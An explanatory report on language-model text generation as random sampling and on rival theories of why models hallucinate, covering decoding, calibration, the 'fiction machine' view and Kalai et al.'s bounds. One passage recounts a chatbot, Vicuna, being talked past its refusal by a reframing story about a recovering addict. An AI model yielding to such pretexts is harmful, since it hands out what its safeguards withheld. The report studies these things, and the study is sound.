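# Text generation as a random walk: why language models produce true and false statements by the same process

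## How a language model picks its words

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, drawing each piece at random from a list of candidates with unequal probabilities. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their output is fluent and often correct, but it also contains hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, such as a wrong date of birth or a court case that never took place. Because each piece is drawn at random, the process can be described as a random walk, and some researchers conclude that it produces true and false statements in the same way. Others agree on how models generate text but attribute false statements to facts that a model could not learn, or to facts that it has stored but fails to reproduce.

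### Tokens and their probabilities

The pieces are called tokens. A token may be a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually 50,000 to 100,000 according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026).

For each text, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. These probabilities form the next-token distribution, a list of positive numbers that add up to 1. Krishnamurthy gives a toy example with the text "The dog chased" and a vocabulary of three words. The scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", which give probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10.

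The network always produces the same list of token probabilities for the same text. Chance enters when a random number selects one token from the list. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) compares this step to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as the probability of its token. What the model has learned determines the lengths of the pieces but not where the dart lands. The program then adds the selected token to the text, and the network computes a new list for the longer text. This repeats until the program selects a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

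The probabilities come from training. Developers show the network a huge body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. Its 0.66 for "cat" is therefore an estimate of how often "cat" would follow in text of this sort, and not, as Aboulalaâ points out, a degree of belief in any proposition about dogs.

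### The tree of continuations

The texts a model could write form a tree with the prompt as its root. Each possible next token is a branch leading to a slightly longer text, which has branches of its own. A path is one complete route from the root to an end token. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, built such trees with GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI, by running it repeatedly on the same prompt and keeping all the continuations. They found the branching very uneven. In some places the most likely token often had a probability above 99%, so the tree barely branched, and in others the probability was spread over many tokens.

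The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

P(path) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × … × P(last token | prompt and all earlier tokens)

*Probabilistic Language Tries* (Magarshak, 2026) gives a small example in which the first token can be A (probability 0.45), B (0.30) or C (0.25). After B, the probability of A is 0.50 instead of 0.45, because a token's probability depends on its position in the tree. The sequence B, A has probability 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15, leaving aside the end token.

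Multiplying token probabilities makes long paths improbable even when nothing is wrong with them. A path of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. A low path probability is therefore no sign of a bad answer. The probability of the answer itself is usually more useful, and it is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that state it. For example, "The Oker", "It is the Oker" and "That would be the Oker" are three paths that state the same answer.

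Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026), in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI*, asked a small Llama 3 model to name the river that flows through the German city of Braunschweig. The correct answer is the Oker. In one run the model named the Oder, a different river, and then added in the same sentence that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. This contradiction could arise because the model cannot change a token once it has written it. The wrong name stayed in the text, and the model computed the distribution for every later token with that name in place.

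### From probabilities to text

Decoding is the rule that turns next-token distributions into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable path, because it considers only the next token at each step. In Magarshak's example, it would begin with A. If no token after A has a probability above 0.30, the best two-token path starting with A has a probability of at most 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135, less than the 0.15 probability of B followed by A. Aboulalaâ says that greedy text also tends to be flat and to fall into loops.

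Sampling almost never reproduces the greedy path. If the top token has a probability of 0.45 at each of ten steps, a sample takes it all ten times about once in 2,900 runs. The trouble with plain sampling is that it can draw any of the thousands of tokens that make no sense but still have a tiny probability. Aboulalaâ supposes that these probabilities add up to 3% at each step. The chance of generating 500 tokens without drawing one of these is then 0.97 to the power of 500, or about one in four million, and a single such token can derail everything after it. Most decoding rules in use address this problem.

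Temperature, written T, sharpens or flattens the distribution before the draw. Each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are divided by their sum so that they add up to 1 again:

new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + … + pₙ^(1/T))

At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. As T falls towards 0 the rule approaches greedy decoding, and as T grows the tokens approach equal probability. In the dog example, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.66 to 0.86 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.50 at T = 2. (Krishnamurthy gives 0.90 and 0.46, which do not follow from the scores.) The ranking of the tokens stays the same at every temperature.

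Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.95. The difference matters because the shape of the distribution changes greatly from step to step. After "The capital of France is", a top-k rule with k = 20 keeps nineteen poor candidates, and after "The story begins with", it may throw away good ones. Nucleus sampling adjusts to this by keeping fewer tokens after the first prompt than after the second.

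Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems in 2026 normally combine temperature with nucleus (top-p) sampling. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the temperature to 1.0 by default for developers, while DeepSeek recommends 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. Developers can no longer change these settings on some models. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a developer sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default.

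### When the random walk is exact

A random walk is a process that moves between states in random steps, where the probabilities for the next step depend only on the present state. Some steps can be more likely than others. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk on a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose links carry the learned probabilities.

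Taken literally, that graph is too small. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" end in the same token, so a walk over single tokens would have to continue both with the same probabilities. Language models plainly do better than that, and the formula that Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves write down uses the whole preceding text. The repair is easy: let the state be the whole text so far. Each state then has a next-token distribution of its own, a step adds one token, and nothing outside the state has any bearing on the next step. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, proved the equivalence for any model that generates text by feeding its own output back in. (A Markov chain is the general name for a process whose next step depends only on its present state.)

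A model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When the text outgrows the window, the oldest tokens drop out, and the state is then the contents of the window. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) describes a model with a window of K tokens as a chain of order K over single tokens and a first-order chain over whole windows. Until the window is full, generation is strictly a walk down a tree, because each step makes the text longer and no state can recur. After that, two different texts may end in the same window, and their branches merge. The limit makes no difference for short answers to short questions, which fit in the window.

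Greedy decoding also fits the description. It is the special case with no randomness, in which one branch at each point has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0.

The random-walk description is exact, but it applies equally to an excellent model and to one with random parameters, because it covers how the program uses probabilities to choose each token and leaves open how the network computes them. The network cannot simply look them up in a table. Zekri and colleagues count about 10^9632 possible transitions for GPT-3, which was trained on some 500 billion tokens, so nearly all of those transitions never appeared in its training text. The network has to work out their probabilities from what it learned from other text, and what it learned may well include facts.

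### What post-training does to the tree

Few people use a base model. Companies put it through post-training, which makes it follow instructions and behave as an assistant. This training uses sample dialogues, human judgments of which of two answers is better, and tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result.

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step (formally, the exponential of the average entropy per token). In the Llama models they studied, post-training cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. They suspect that post-training mostly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", which lead into narrow parts of the tree of possible texts that the base model already had. When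 they gave such openings to base models, they saw a similar narrowing, which lends this explanation some support.

Reward-based training changes the probabilities in the random walk, but the program still picks each word by drawing from them. Aboulalaâ shows that the ideal result of the usual method is the old distribution over responses with new weights, so that responses with a high reward become more likely and the others less likely.

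### Three invented questions

The three questions below and the probabilities of their answers are invented to make the arguments about false output easier to follow. Each question has one true answer and two plausible false ones. Each answer is a single token, so the token, the path and the answer all have the same probability.

| Invented question | True answer | False answer 1 | False answer 2 |
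|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Sampling at T = 1 gives the true answer to A in 40% of runs, to B in 30% and to C in 4%. Greedy decoding is always right on A and always wrong on B and C.

In this report, any of the false answers counts as a hallucination if the model produces it, whatever its probability or cause. Krishnamurthy reserves the word for false claims to which the model gives high probability. That might exclude the 0.25 answer to A, though it would mislead a user just as much. Fingscheidt and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include invention that the user wants, as in a story.

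A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 40% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.40 are true. Calibration describes many answers together, so the answer to a single question can't show that a model is poorly calibrated. Even a perfectly calibrated model could give the false answer to question C a probability of 0.95, since 5 in 100 of its answers at that probability should be false.

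Aboulalaâ warns that training calibrates a base model to the frequency of the next token, not to the truth of the resulting sentence. If 60% of the texts that raise question B repeat the same popular mistake, then 0.60 is the correct probability for the token that states it, even though the answer is false.

### Three meanings of "confident"

People call a model's answer confident for at least three reasons, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

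One is that the answer has a high probability, like the 0.95 in question C. For answers longer than one token, it matters whether this means the probability of one exact wording or of all wordings combined, because an answer that can be worded many ways can be very likely overall even when each wording is rare.

A model may give the same answer each time someone samples it. Self-consistency, a standard method that *Entropy-Tree* (2026) summarises, uses this agreement by sampling several lines of reasoning and keeping the most frequent final answer. With plain sampling at T = 1, the share of runs that give an answer estimates its probability, so higher agreement indicates higher probability. At other settings, the share may not match the probability. Under greedy decoding, for example, the model gives the 0.40 answer to question A every time, and this perfect agreement comes only from the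 decoding rule.

The third is tone, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues have in mind when they write that models often produce output "expressed with confidence". An assertive sentence is a string of tokens like any other, so "It is definitely" can come before the false answer to question A, which has a probability of 0.25, as easily as before the true one. A hedge can also come before an answer with a probability of 0.95.

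## The view that true and invented statements come from one process

A language model draws each token in the same way whether the resulting sentence is true or false. Some researchers think this explains hallucination. They don't consider a false answer a malfunction, because the program did the same thing it does when the answer is true. Machine-learning researchers and philosophers raised the idea several times between 2021 and 2024, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues stated it in full in December 2025.

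### Branching stories and fiction machines

The picture of branching text comes from Reynolds and McDonell (2021), who were writing about fiction. They built a writing tool on GPT-3, and five test users wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with it. Continuations of the same text differ, they argued, because events can unfold differently from the same situation and because the text may leave the situation itself open. If a story has not established whether the hero's mysterious mentor is good or evil, the mentor will be good in some branches and evil in others. Reynolds and McDonell did not discuss false statements, but the same point applies to them. If neither the prompt nor anything the network has learned determines which river flows through a town, different branches will name different rivers, and each will stay consistent with the river it named.

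In *Borges and AI*, Bottou and Schölkopf (2023) used the branching picture to make an argument about truth. They drew on the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges, whose story "The Garden of Forking Paths" describes a novel in which every possible outcome occurs. Bottou and Schölkopf imagine an infinite collection of all the texts that a person could read and at least superficially understand. A machine scans a paper tape with a few words on it, picks at random one place in the collection where those words occur, prints the word that follows there on the tape, and repeats the process. The tape always matches some text in the collection, so whatever the machine prints is plausible. They call this a perfect language model and treat real models as approximations of it.

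In such a collection, they write, "nothing tells the true from the false". The machine needs knowledge of what fits the story on the tape. A continuation that moved Sherlock Holmes away from Baker Street would fit poorly, even though Holmes is fictional. A real model repeats claims from its training text and fills the gaps with inventions, and either can be true or false. For example, it may faithfully copy a popular mistake or invent a detail that happens to be true.

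Bottou and Schölkopf describe post-training as an attempt to cut unwanted branches off the tree, but they doubt that it removes them for good. In their example, the small chatbot Vicuna refuses to tell a user where Jack can find illegal things. When the user explains that Jack is a recovering addict who needs to know which places in New York to avoid, Vicuna starts listing them. For factual errors, they suggest separate "verification machines" that would check the stories against the world, and they leave open whether training could ever turn a fiction machine into a verification machine.

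The thought experiment leaves out how common each text is. Picking at random from an infinite collection requires a rule for how likely each place is, and the machine's accuracy depends entirely on that rule. If nine in ten picks for a sentence about Braunschweig's river lead to "Oker", the machine prints the right name nine times in ten without checking anything. A fiction machine can be very accurate on subjects where the texts it imitates are accurate.

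### What novels add

Developers train language models on a great deal of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a count in *The Atlantic* that found about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Much of a novel reads like statements of fact about people who never lived. Training scores next-token predictions the same way in a novel as in an encyclopaedia, so a network that predicts novels well must give high probability to many false sentences.

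Roland and So used BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides, to test what novels contribute as training data. They trained one version on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and another on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. On Wikipedia articles that were not in either training set, the Wikipedia version predicted 65% of hidden words correctly and the mixed version 63%. The mixed version was better at pronouns such as "you" and "her" and at words common in dialogue. It was worse at people's names, and "michelle" and "ronnie" were among the five words on which it fell furthest behind. On novels that were not in the training data, it predicted 66% correctly, against 54% for the Wikipedia version.

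Roland and So conclude that fiction teaches a model to keep track of people whose identities the text itself establishes. Writing a convincing biography of an invented person takes the same skill. The two-point loss on Wikipedia is poor evidence that novels damage a model's grasp of facts, because the mixed version also had a quarter less Wikipedia to learn from and most hidden words do not state facts.

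A language model can also invent statements without being trained on novels. Roland and So generated text from the version trained only on Wikipedia by hiding and replacing random words hundreds of times. One resulting sentence, in good encyclopaedia style, described parliamentary elections in British India, with "lok sabha" in brackets, on 17 October and 4 November 1902. The event is false, since the Lok Sabha is the lower house of independent India's parliament and dates from 1952.

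Fiction strengthens the argument in one respect, because it shows that training cannot be rewarding truth in general. But distinguishing fiction from reference text also helps a network predict what comes next, since a sentence from a romance and one from an encyclopaedia need different continuations. The mixed version gained 12 points on novels and lost only 2 on Wikipedia, which suggests that it had learned to make this distinction. A factual question looks much more like the start of a reference text than the start of a novel.

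### Dreams and indifference

In December 2023 Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "hallucination is all LLMs do". In the post, which Willison (2023) reproduced on a blog, he called language models "dream machines". By his account, a prompt starts the dream, the model's hazy recollection of its training documents guides it, and the result is usually useful. People call the result a hallucination only when it is factually wrong.

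Karpathy applied the word "hallucination" to all output, true or false, so his remark describes how models generate text but doesn't address how often that text is false. His phrase "hazy recollection" is also consistent with a model having stored some information. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he acknowledged that hallucinations are a problem when people use models as assistants and saw room for improvement.

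In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater objected to the word "hallucination". Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* gives their case for general readers. They argue that when Macbeth sees a dagger that is not there, his normally reliable eyesight has failed him, whereas a language model has no such faculty to fail. They prefer the word "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. In their view, a program cannot care about anything, so all its output is bullshit, even when it is true.

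They also write that "nothing about the process checks whether the text is true", and that there is little reason to connect the output with any internal representation. These are separate claims. A thermometer checks nothing, but people can rely on it because the temperature determines its reading. Whether a model's output depends on facts in some comparable way is a question about the network, and the absence of a check for truth does not settle it.

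### The argument from the graph walk

Quattrociocchi and colleagues express these ideas in terms of probability. They argue that a model produces an answer through a series of local draws, each using only the probabilities for the next token. No later step checks the answer as a whole, and what looks like a conclusion is only the point where the draws stopped.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues then explain why the answers can look so stable. People use some constructions and framings far more than others, so probability concentrates in a few regions that random paths seldom leave. A model may well give the same answer ten times in a row, which a user may take for a settled belief. They attribute the repetition to this concentration and write, "What stabilizes is a distribution, not a meaning." They cite general mathematical results about high-dimensional random processes, not measurements from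 language models. Their explanation also fits true answers as well as false ones. "Paris" is a highly probable continuation of "The capital of France is", so concentration can explain why an answer recurs but can't show whether it is true.

On this view, decoding settings do not help, because temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling change how text is drawn from the probabilities without adding any objective tied to truth. A lower temperature favours answers that were already likely. In the three invented questions, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance of the true answer from 40% to 46% on question A, but cuts it from 30% to 20% on question B and from 4% to 0.2% on question C.

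Fingscheidt and colleagues saw something similar when they asked a model about Braunschweig's river under three settings for the minimum probability a token needed to be sampled. With no minimum, the model answered "Ocker", a misspelling. With a minimum of 6% it named the Oste, and with 15% the Oder, both real rivers elsewhere. They report only one answer for each setting, so the differences may be due to chance. They still expect narrower sampling to make output more truthful, because always taking the most likely token gives the fewest errors if the probabilities are good estimates. The probabilities are good estimates for question A but not for question B. Narrower sampling doesn't add correct information to a model, but it should usually help if the model's most likely answers are usually true.

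Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that ungrounded output is the default and that hallucinations should be expected. Output agrees with the world only when the probabilities happen to match the facts or when an outside mechanism constrains them. They write that "there is no internal symmetry break between truthful and false continuations". A symmetry break would be a point in the process where the model began to treat true and false continuations differently.

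Training can make a language model's probabilities agree with the facts for a reason, not by coincidence. People wrote "Oker" in texts about Braunschweig because the Oker flows there, and training on those texts raised the word's probability. This fails where people have written very little or have repeated the same mistake.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues do not expect larger models to change this. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, which makes its text more fluent and coherent, but it still estimates what people would write. They think that looking up documents or using other tools makes a system more convincing without adding to its knowledge. They call the result Epistemia, a condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and users feel that they know something without having judged it.

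They add that epistemia persists even when a model's output is accurate and calibrated. It is therefore a claim about how people form beliefs, and counting a model's errors could not refute it. The symmetry claim is about the model itself, so experiments can provide evidence for or against it.

Quattrociocchi has continued to describe text generation as a random walk. In slides for a 2026 conference of GARR, the Italian research network, he describes a walk on a graph whose nodes are tokens and which has no "epistemic attractors". These would be places in the graph that drew paths towards them because they were true.

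### Tokens as nodes, and the word "ergodic"

Two parts of the mathematical description do not fit how language models work. One is the graph, whose nodes are single tokens but would need to be whole texts. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call their walk "time-inhomogeneous", meaning that its transition probabilities may change from one step to the next, but this does not solve the problem. Suppose a prompt asks for a country and its capital, and one path has reached "France, whose capital is" and another "Italy, whose capital is". Both have taken the same number of steps and are at the token "is", so a time-inhomogeneous walk over tokens would have to give them the same probabilities for the next token.

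The other problem is the statement that text generation is "an ergodic process under statistical constraints". A Markov chain is ergodic, roughly, if it can get from any state to any other and does not repeat in a fixed cycle. It then settles into a single long-run distribution, wherever it started. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states these conditions for simple models that use a fixed number of previous tokens. Zekri and colleagues proved that a language model with a finite context window also has a single long-run distribution. As old tokens drop out of the window, the prompt's influence on the output eventually fades.

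How long that takes depends heavily on the model and its settings. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model on sequences of 0s and 1s, with a window of three digits. It settled after 300 steps at T = 1 and after 30 at T = 2, but had not settled after a million at T = 0.2. For the general case they proved that after n steps, the probability of being in any given state differs from its long-run value by at most

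(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

Here K is the length of the window, ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of complete windows generated, and ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. GPT-3 has more than 10^9,600 possible full windows. The probabilities of reaching them add up to 1, so ε must be smaller than 10^−9,600, and the bound begins to fall noticeably only after some 10^9,600 tokens. A real model may settle much sooner than the bound guarantees, but an answer of a few hundred tokens usually ends before the window is full. The proof also assumes that every token has a nonzero probability, whereas top-k and nucleus sampling set most of them to zero.

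Ordinary answers also stop. *The magnitude of categories of texts enriched by language models* (2025) treats the end symbol as an absorbing state, one that a chain cannot leave. A chain with such a state cannot get from every state to every other, and it can only settle into having stopped. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) rejects the word "ergodic" because the characters and setting chosen at the start of a story limit everything that can happen later. That description is right for a text of normal length, but such dependence does not rule out ergodicity in the very long run, since the chains that Zekri and colleagues studied remember a full window and still settle.

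Ergodicity would not help the one-process view anyway. Once a chain has settled into its long-run distribution, its output no longer depends on the prompt, so it would have nothing to do with the user's question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also write elsewhere in the paper that the system "does not converge", which is hard to reconcile with ergodicity, since an ergodic chain converges to such a distribution. They probably mean, more loosely, that generation ranges over likely text without moving toward the truth, and their argument works just as well without the term.

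### A reply about the comparison with people

Cabitza and Colombo replied to the paper in *Beyond Epistemia* in July 2026. They accept the warning that fluent text can be mistaken for knowledge. They too find the graph walk inadequate as a technical description, because the probabilities depend on a changing context and on what many layers of the network compute from it. They add that even a perfect description of the mechanism would not settle what the text is worth, just as explaining how ink reaches paper does not settle whether a written argument is sound.

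Cabitza and Colombo object mainly to the comparison with people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues match seven stages of human judgment with seven stages in a language model and find a gap at each. Cabitza and Colombo reply that the human in this comparison has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions that catch mistakes, while the model lacks the search tools, interfaces and users that surround it in practice. They argue that this set-up created much of the gap. People on their own also misjudge how confident they should be and fail to withhold judgment when they should, and written records, replication and review make up for some of this. Telescopes and databases are useful for finding things out when people check and interpret the results, even though telescopes do not see and databases do not remember.

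This moves the job of sorting true from false from the model to the practice around it, much as Bottou and Schölkopf do with their verification machines. Cabitza and Colombo agree that a model has no understanding or responsibility of its own. In *The Fiction Machine*, Bottou and Schölkopf (2025) go further in likening people to models. They argue that people understand a historical battle by imagining how it might have gone if the general had chosen differently or the weather had been better, so "we ourselves are fiction machines". Researchers can therefore agree that models write fiction and still hold opposite views on how much models differ from people.

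Neither *Beyond Epistemia* nor *The Fiction Machine* settles whether anything inside a model distinguishes its true answers from its false ones.

### Three claims of rising strength

People who hold the one-process view tend to run together three claims that need different support.

The weakest version of this view is that the sampling step does not check truth. This is true by definition, because the step takes only a list of probabilities and a random number and returns a token. For the same reason, the claim implies nothing about how often a model is wrong. If the true answer to every question had a probability of 1, the model would never make a mistake, even though the sampling step would still check nothing.

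A stronger claim is that false continuations often have high probability. This is an empirical claim about particular models, and there are good reasons to expect it to be true, such as popular mistakes in the training text. The Braunschweig test provides one example of a high-probability false continuation, since the program produced the wrong name "Oder" even after discarding all tokens below 15%. But one example does not show that such cases are common. Their frequency must vary with the model, the subject and the wording of the question, and it cannot be derived from the description of generation as a walk.

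The strongest claim is that nothing in the model tracks truth or uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that "LLMs lack metacognition entirely", where metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They say that models cannot track how reliable their own representations are, and that a phrase like "I'm not sure" is only more text. They assume this claim rather than derive it from the graph walk, since their first explanation of hallucination already describes the model as one that does not encode truth conditions.

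The two weaker claims do not imply it either. Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions with greedy decoding and give the same answers, 75 of which are true. The models differ only in the probabilities they assign to those answers.

| Questions | True answers, both models | Probability of each answer in model X | Probability of each answer in model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
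| Other 50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Neither model checks anything when it selects a token. Both give 25 false answers, each with a probability of at least 0.60. Both are also calibrated, since 90% of X's answers at 0.90 are true, as are 60% of its answers at 0.60 and 75% of Y's answers at 0.75. But a user of model X who discarded every answer below 0.75 would remove 20 of the 25 false answers, but also lose 30 true ones. A user of model Y could not filter answers this way, because its probabilities are the same for true and false answers. The two weaker claims are true of both X and Y, so they cannot show that real models are like Y. Even in model Y, the network's internal activations might differ between true and false answers without affecting the probabilities. Only experiments on real models can determine which case applies.

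Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that having a useful probability does not mean that anything checks the answer. Model X prints an answer at 0.60 as fluently as one at 0.90, and ordinary decoding does not withhold the less likely answer. That is correct, but it describes how the program uses the probabilities, and a developer could add a rule that withholds answers below some threshold. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also write that people can refrain from judging, whereas "LLMs must predict". A model does have to produce a token at every step, but "I don't know" also consists of tokens and can be the most likely response. Researchers can measure whether a model gives that response high probability on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

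## The view that invention comes from unlearnable facts and rewarded guessing

A language model would seldom hallucinate if "I don't know" were its most likely response to every question it would otherwise get wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) proposes two reasons why models don't behave this way. First, a base model learns to imitate text full of facts that follow no pattern, so it also assigns some probability to invented facts of the same kind. Second, developers judge models by tests that give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing.

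This view builds on two earlier papers. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), presented at a computing conference in 2024, proved a lower limit on how often certain base models hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, extended the proof to models that answer questions and added the argument that tests reward guessing.

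### Why true training text still leads to false statements

Models copy some false statements from their training text. To exclude this cause, Kalai and colleagues assume that the text contains no errors and ask whether a model trained on it would still write false sentences.

A program that repeats its training documents word for word makes no mistakes, and neither does one that always writes "I don't know". But both are very bad at predicting new text, which is what base models are trained to do. A model that perfectly matched the distribution behind the text would also make no mistakes, but learning that distribution would take far too much text. A model that learns from a limited amount has to give some probability to sentences it has never seen, and many of these are false.

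Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor gives them a fair amount of probability. This helps a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna". If a program uses the same probabilities to write such sentences itself, nearly all of them will be false.

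Birthdays show how training produces this result. Training penalises the model for each piece of text by the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the penalty would be infinite if a date the model had ruled out then appeared. If the model has no information about a person's birthday, its best prediction gives each of the 365 dates (leaving out 29 February) a probability of 1/365. A program that samples from this prediction will state a false birthday 364 times out of 365.

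### The "Is it valid?" problem

Kalai and colleagues make the argument precise by comparing text generation with the task of labeling texts as valid or not. They take a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid or an error. For the labeling task, they draw half of the texts from the error-free training distribution and the other half uniformly at random from the errors.

Any language model can do this task. It labels a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it as an error. Theorem 1 in the *Nature* paper connects the model's mistakes in labelling with its mistakes in writing:

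generative error ≥ 2 × classification error − (number of valid responses / number of errors) − δ

Generative error is the probability that the model writes an error. The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts with a probability above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

The proof deals with texts above and below the threshold separately. Each false text above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the generative error as to the classification error.

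Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts that it rejects. If these texts make up 10% of the test, they make up 20% of the training distribution, because only half of the test is drawn from that distribution. When δ is small, the model must also give about 20% of its probability to texts below the threshold. Nearly all of this goes to false texts, because there are few valid texts below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

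Suppose that a model labels 10% of the items wrongly, that each birthday question has one valid answer and 364 false ones, and that δ is 0.01. Then

generative error ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 − 0.01 ≈ 0.187

The model must give false answers at least 18.7% of the time. If "I don't know" also counts as a valid response, the fraction becomes 2/364 and the minimum falls to 18.5%.

The lower limit can be very close to the true error rate. If a model gives every date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364, it labels every date as an error. It is then wrong about the valid half of the test, so its classification error is 0.5. Since δ is 0, the theorem gives a limit of 1 − 1/364, or 363/364, and the actual error rate is 364/365.

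The theorem would be of little use if δ were large, but Kalai and colleagues argue that δ should be small in a base model. If it were large, training would not yet have reached a minimum, because scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together would still reduce the training penalty. A small δ is a weak requirement, and even a model that gives every text the same probability meets it. It also differs from ordinary calibration, because δ compares the model's probabilities with the training text, not with the truth.

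### Facts that appear only once

Applying the theorem requires knowing how often the model would label texts wrongly. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate this from the training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. In a random sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new.

Suppose that the training text contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and that 200 of these are each the only mention of a particular person's birthday. Then about 20% of further mentions drawn from the same source should concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A base model can only guess these birthdays and will get almost all wrong, so its error rate on birthdays should be at least about 20%.

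In this argument, the model makes its mistakes about people who are missing from the training text, not those mentioned once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes an ideal model that reproduces every answer it has seen, even those it saw only once, and guesses evenly among the possible answers to all other questions. Its error rate is almost exactly the share of facts seen once, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate.

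The full result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

generative error ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts seen once, |E| is the smallest number of false answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The third term allows for chance in the sample and matters unless N is very large. For birthdays, with s = 0.20 and δ = 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples, but 19% with a billion.

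The proof also requires strong assumptions. The correct answer to each question must be a random choice, independent of the answers to all other questions, and there must be only one way to write it. The training text must be free of errors, and the questions put to the model must come from the same distribution as those in the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this last assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors when it fails. But its failure could also reduce errors, since people who mostly ask about celebrities will see fewer mistakes than the formula implies.

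Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not stop a base model from inventing answers. The theorem allows for text in which some questions receive that reply, and a base model will learn to give it about as often as the text does. But those replies depend on what the writers knew rather than what the model has seen. When the ideal model in the supplement has not seen an answer, it says "I don't know" as often as the text does and guesses the rest of the time.

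The theory also uses "fact" in an unusual sense. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework of Kalai and Vempala has no separate idea of truth, and that a statement is a fact if it belongs to the body of documents the training text comes from. If that body is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination. The theorems therefore measure how far a model departs from its source, and a departure from the source is the same as a falsehood only if the source contains every relevant truth and no errors.

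### Tests with controlled training data

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. The facts came from the film database IMDb, and each listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Every model learned from 10,000 of these statements and then generated 10,000 of its own. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The share of false statements stayed well below 100% because the models also became less calibrated, and the theorem subtracts miscalibration from the limit.

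Miao and Kearns then gave four small transformers, the kind of network that modern language models use, further training on made-up biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once. In one model, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40% and made the model less calibrated. This fits the theory, in which a model can hallucinate less than the limit if it is less calibrated. But late repetition increased hallucinations in two of the other models, which did better when the repetition came early.

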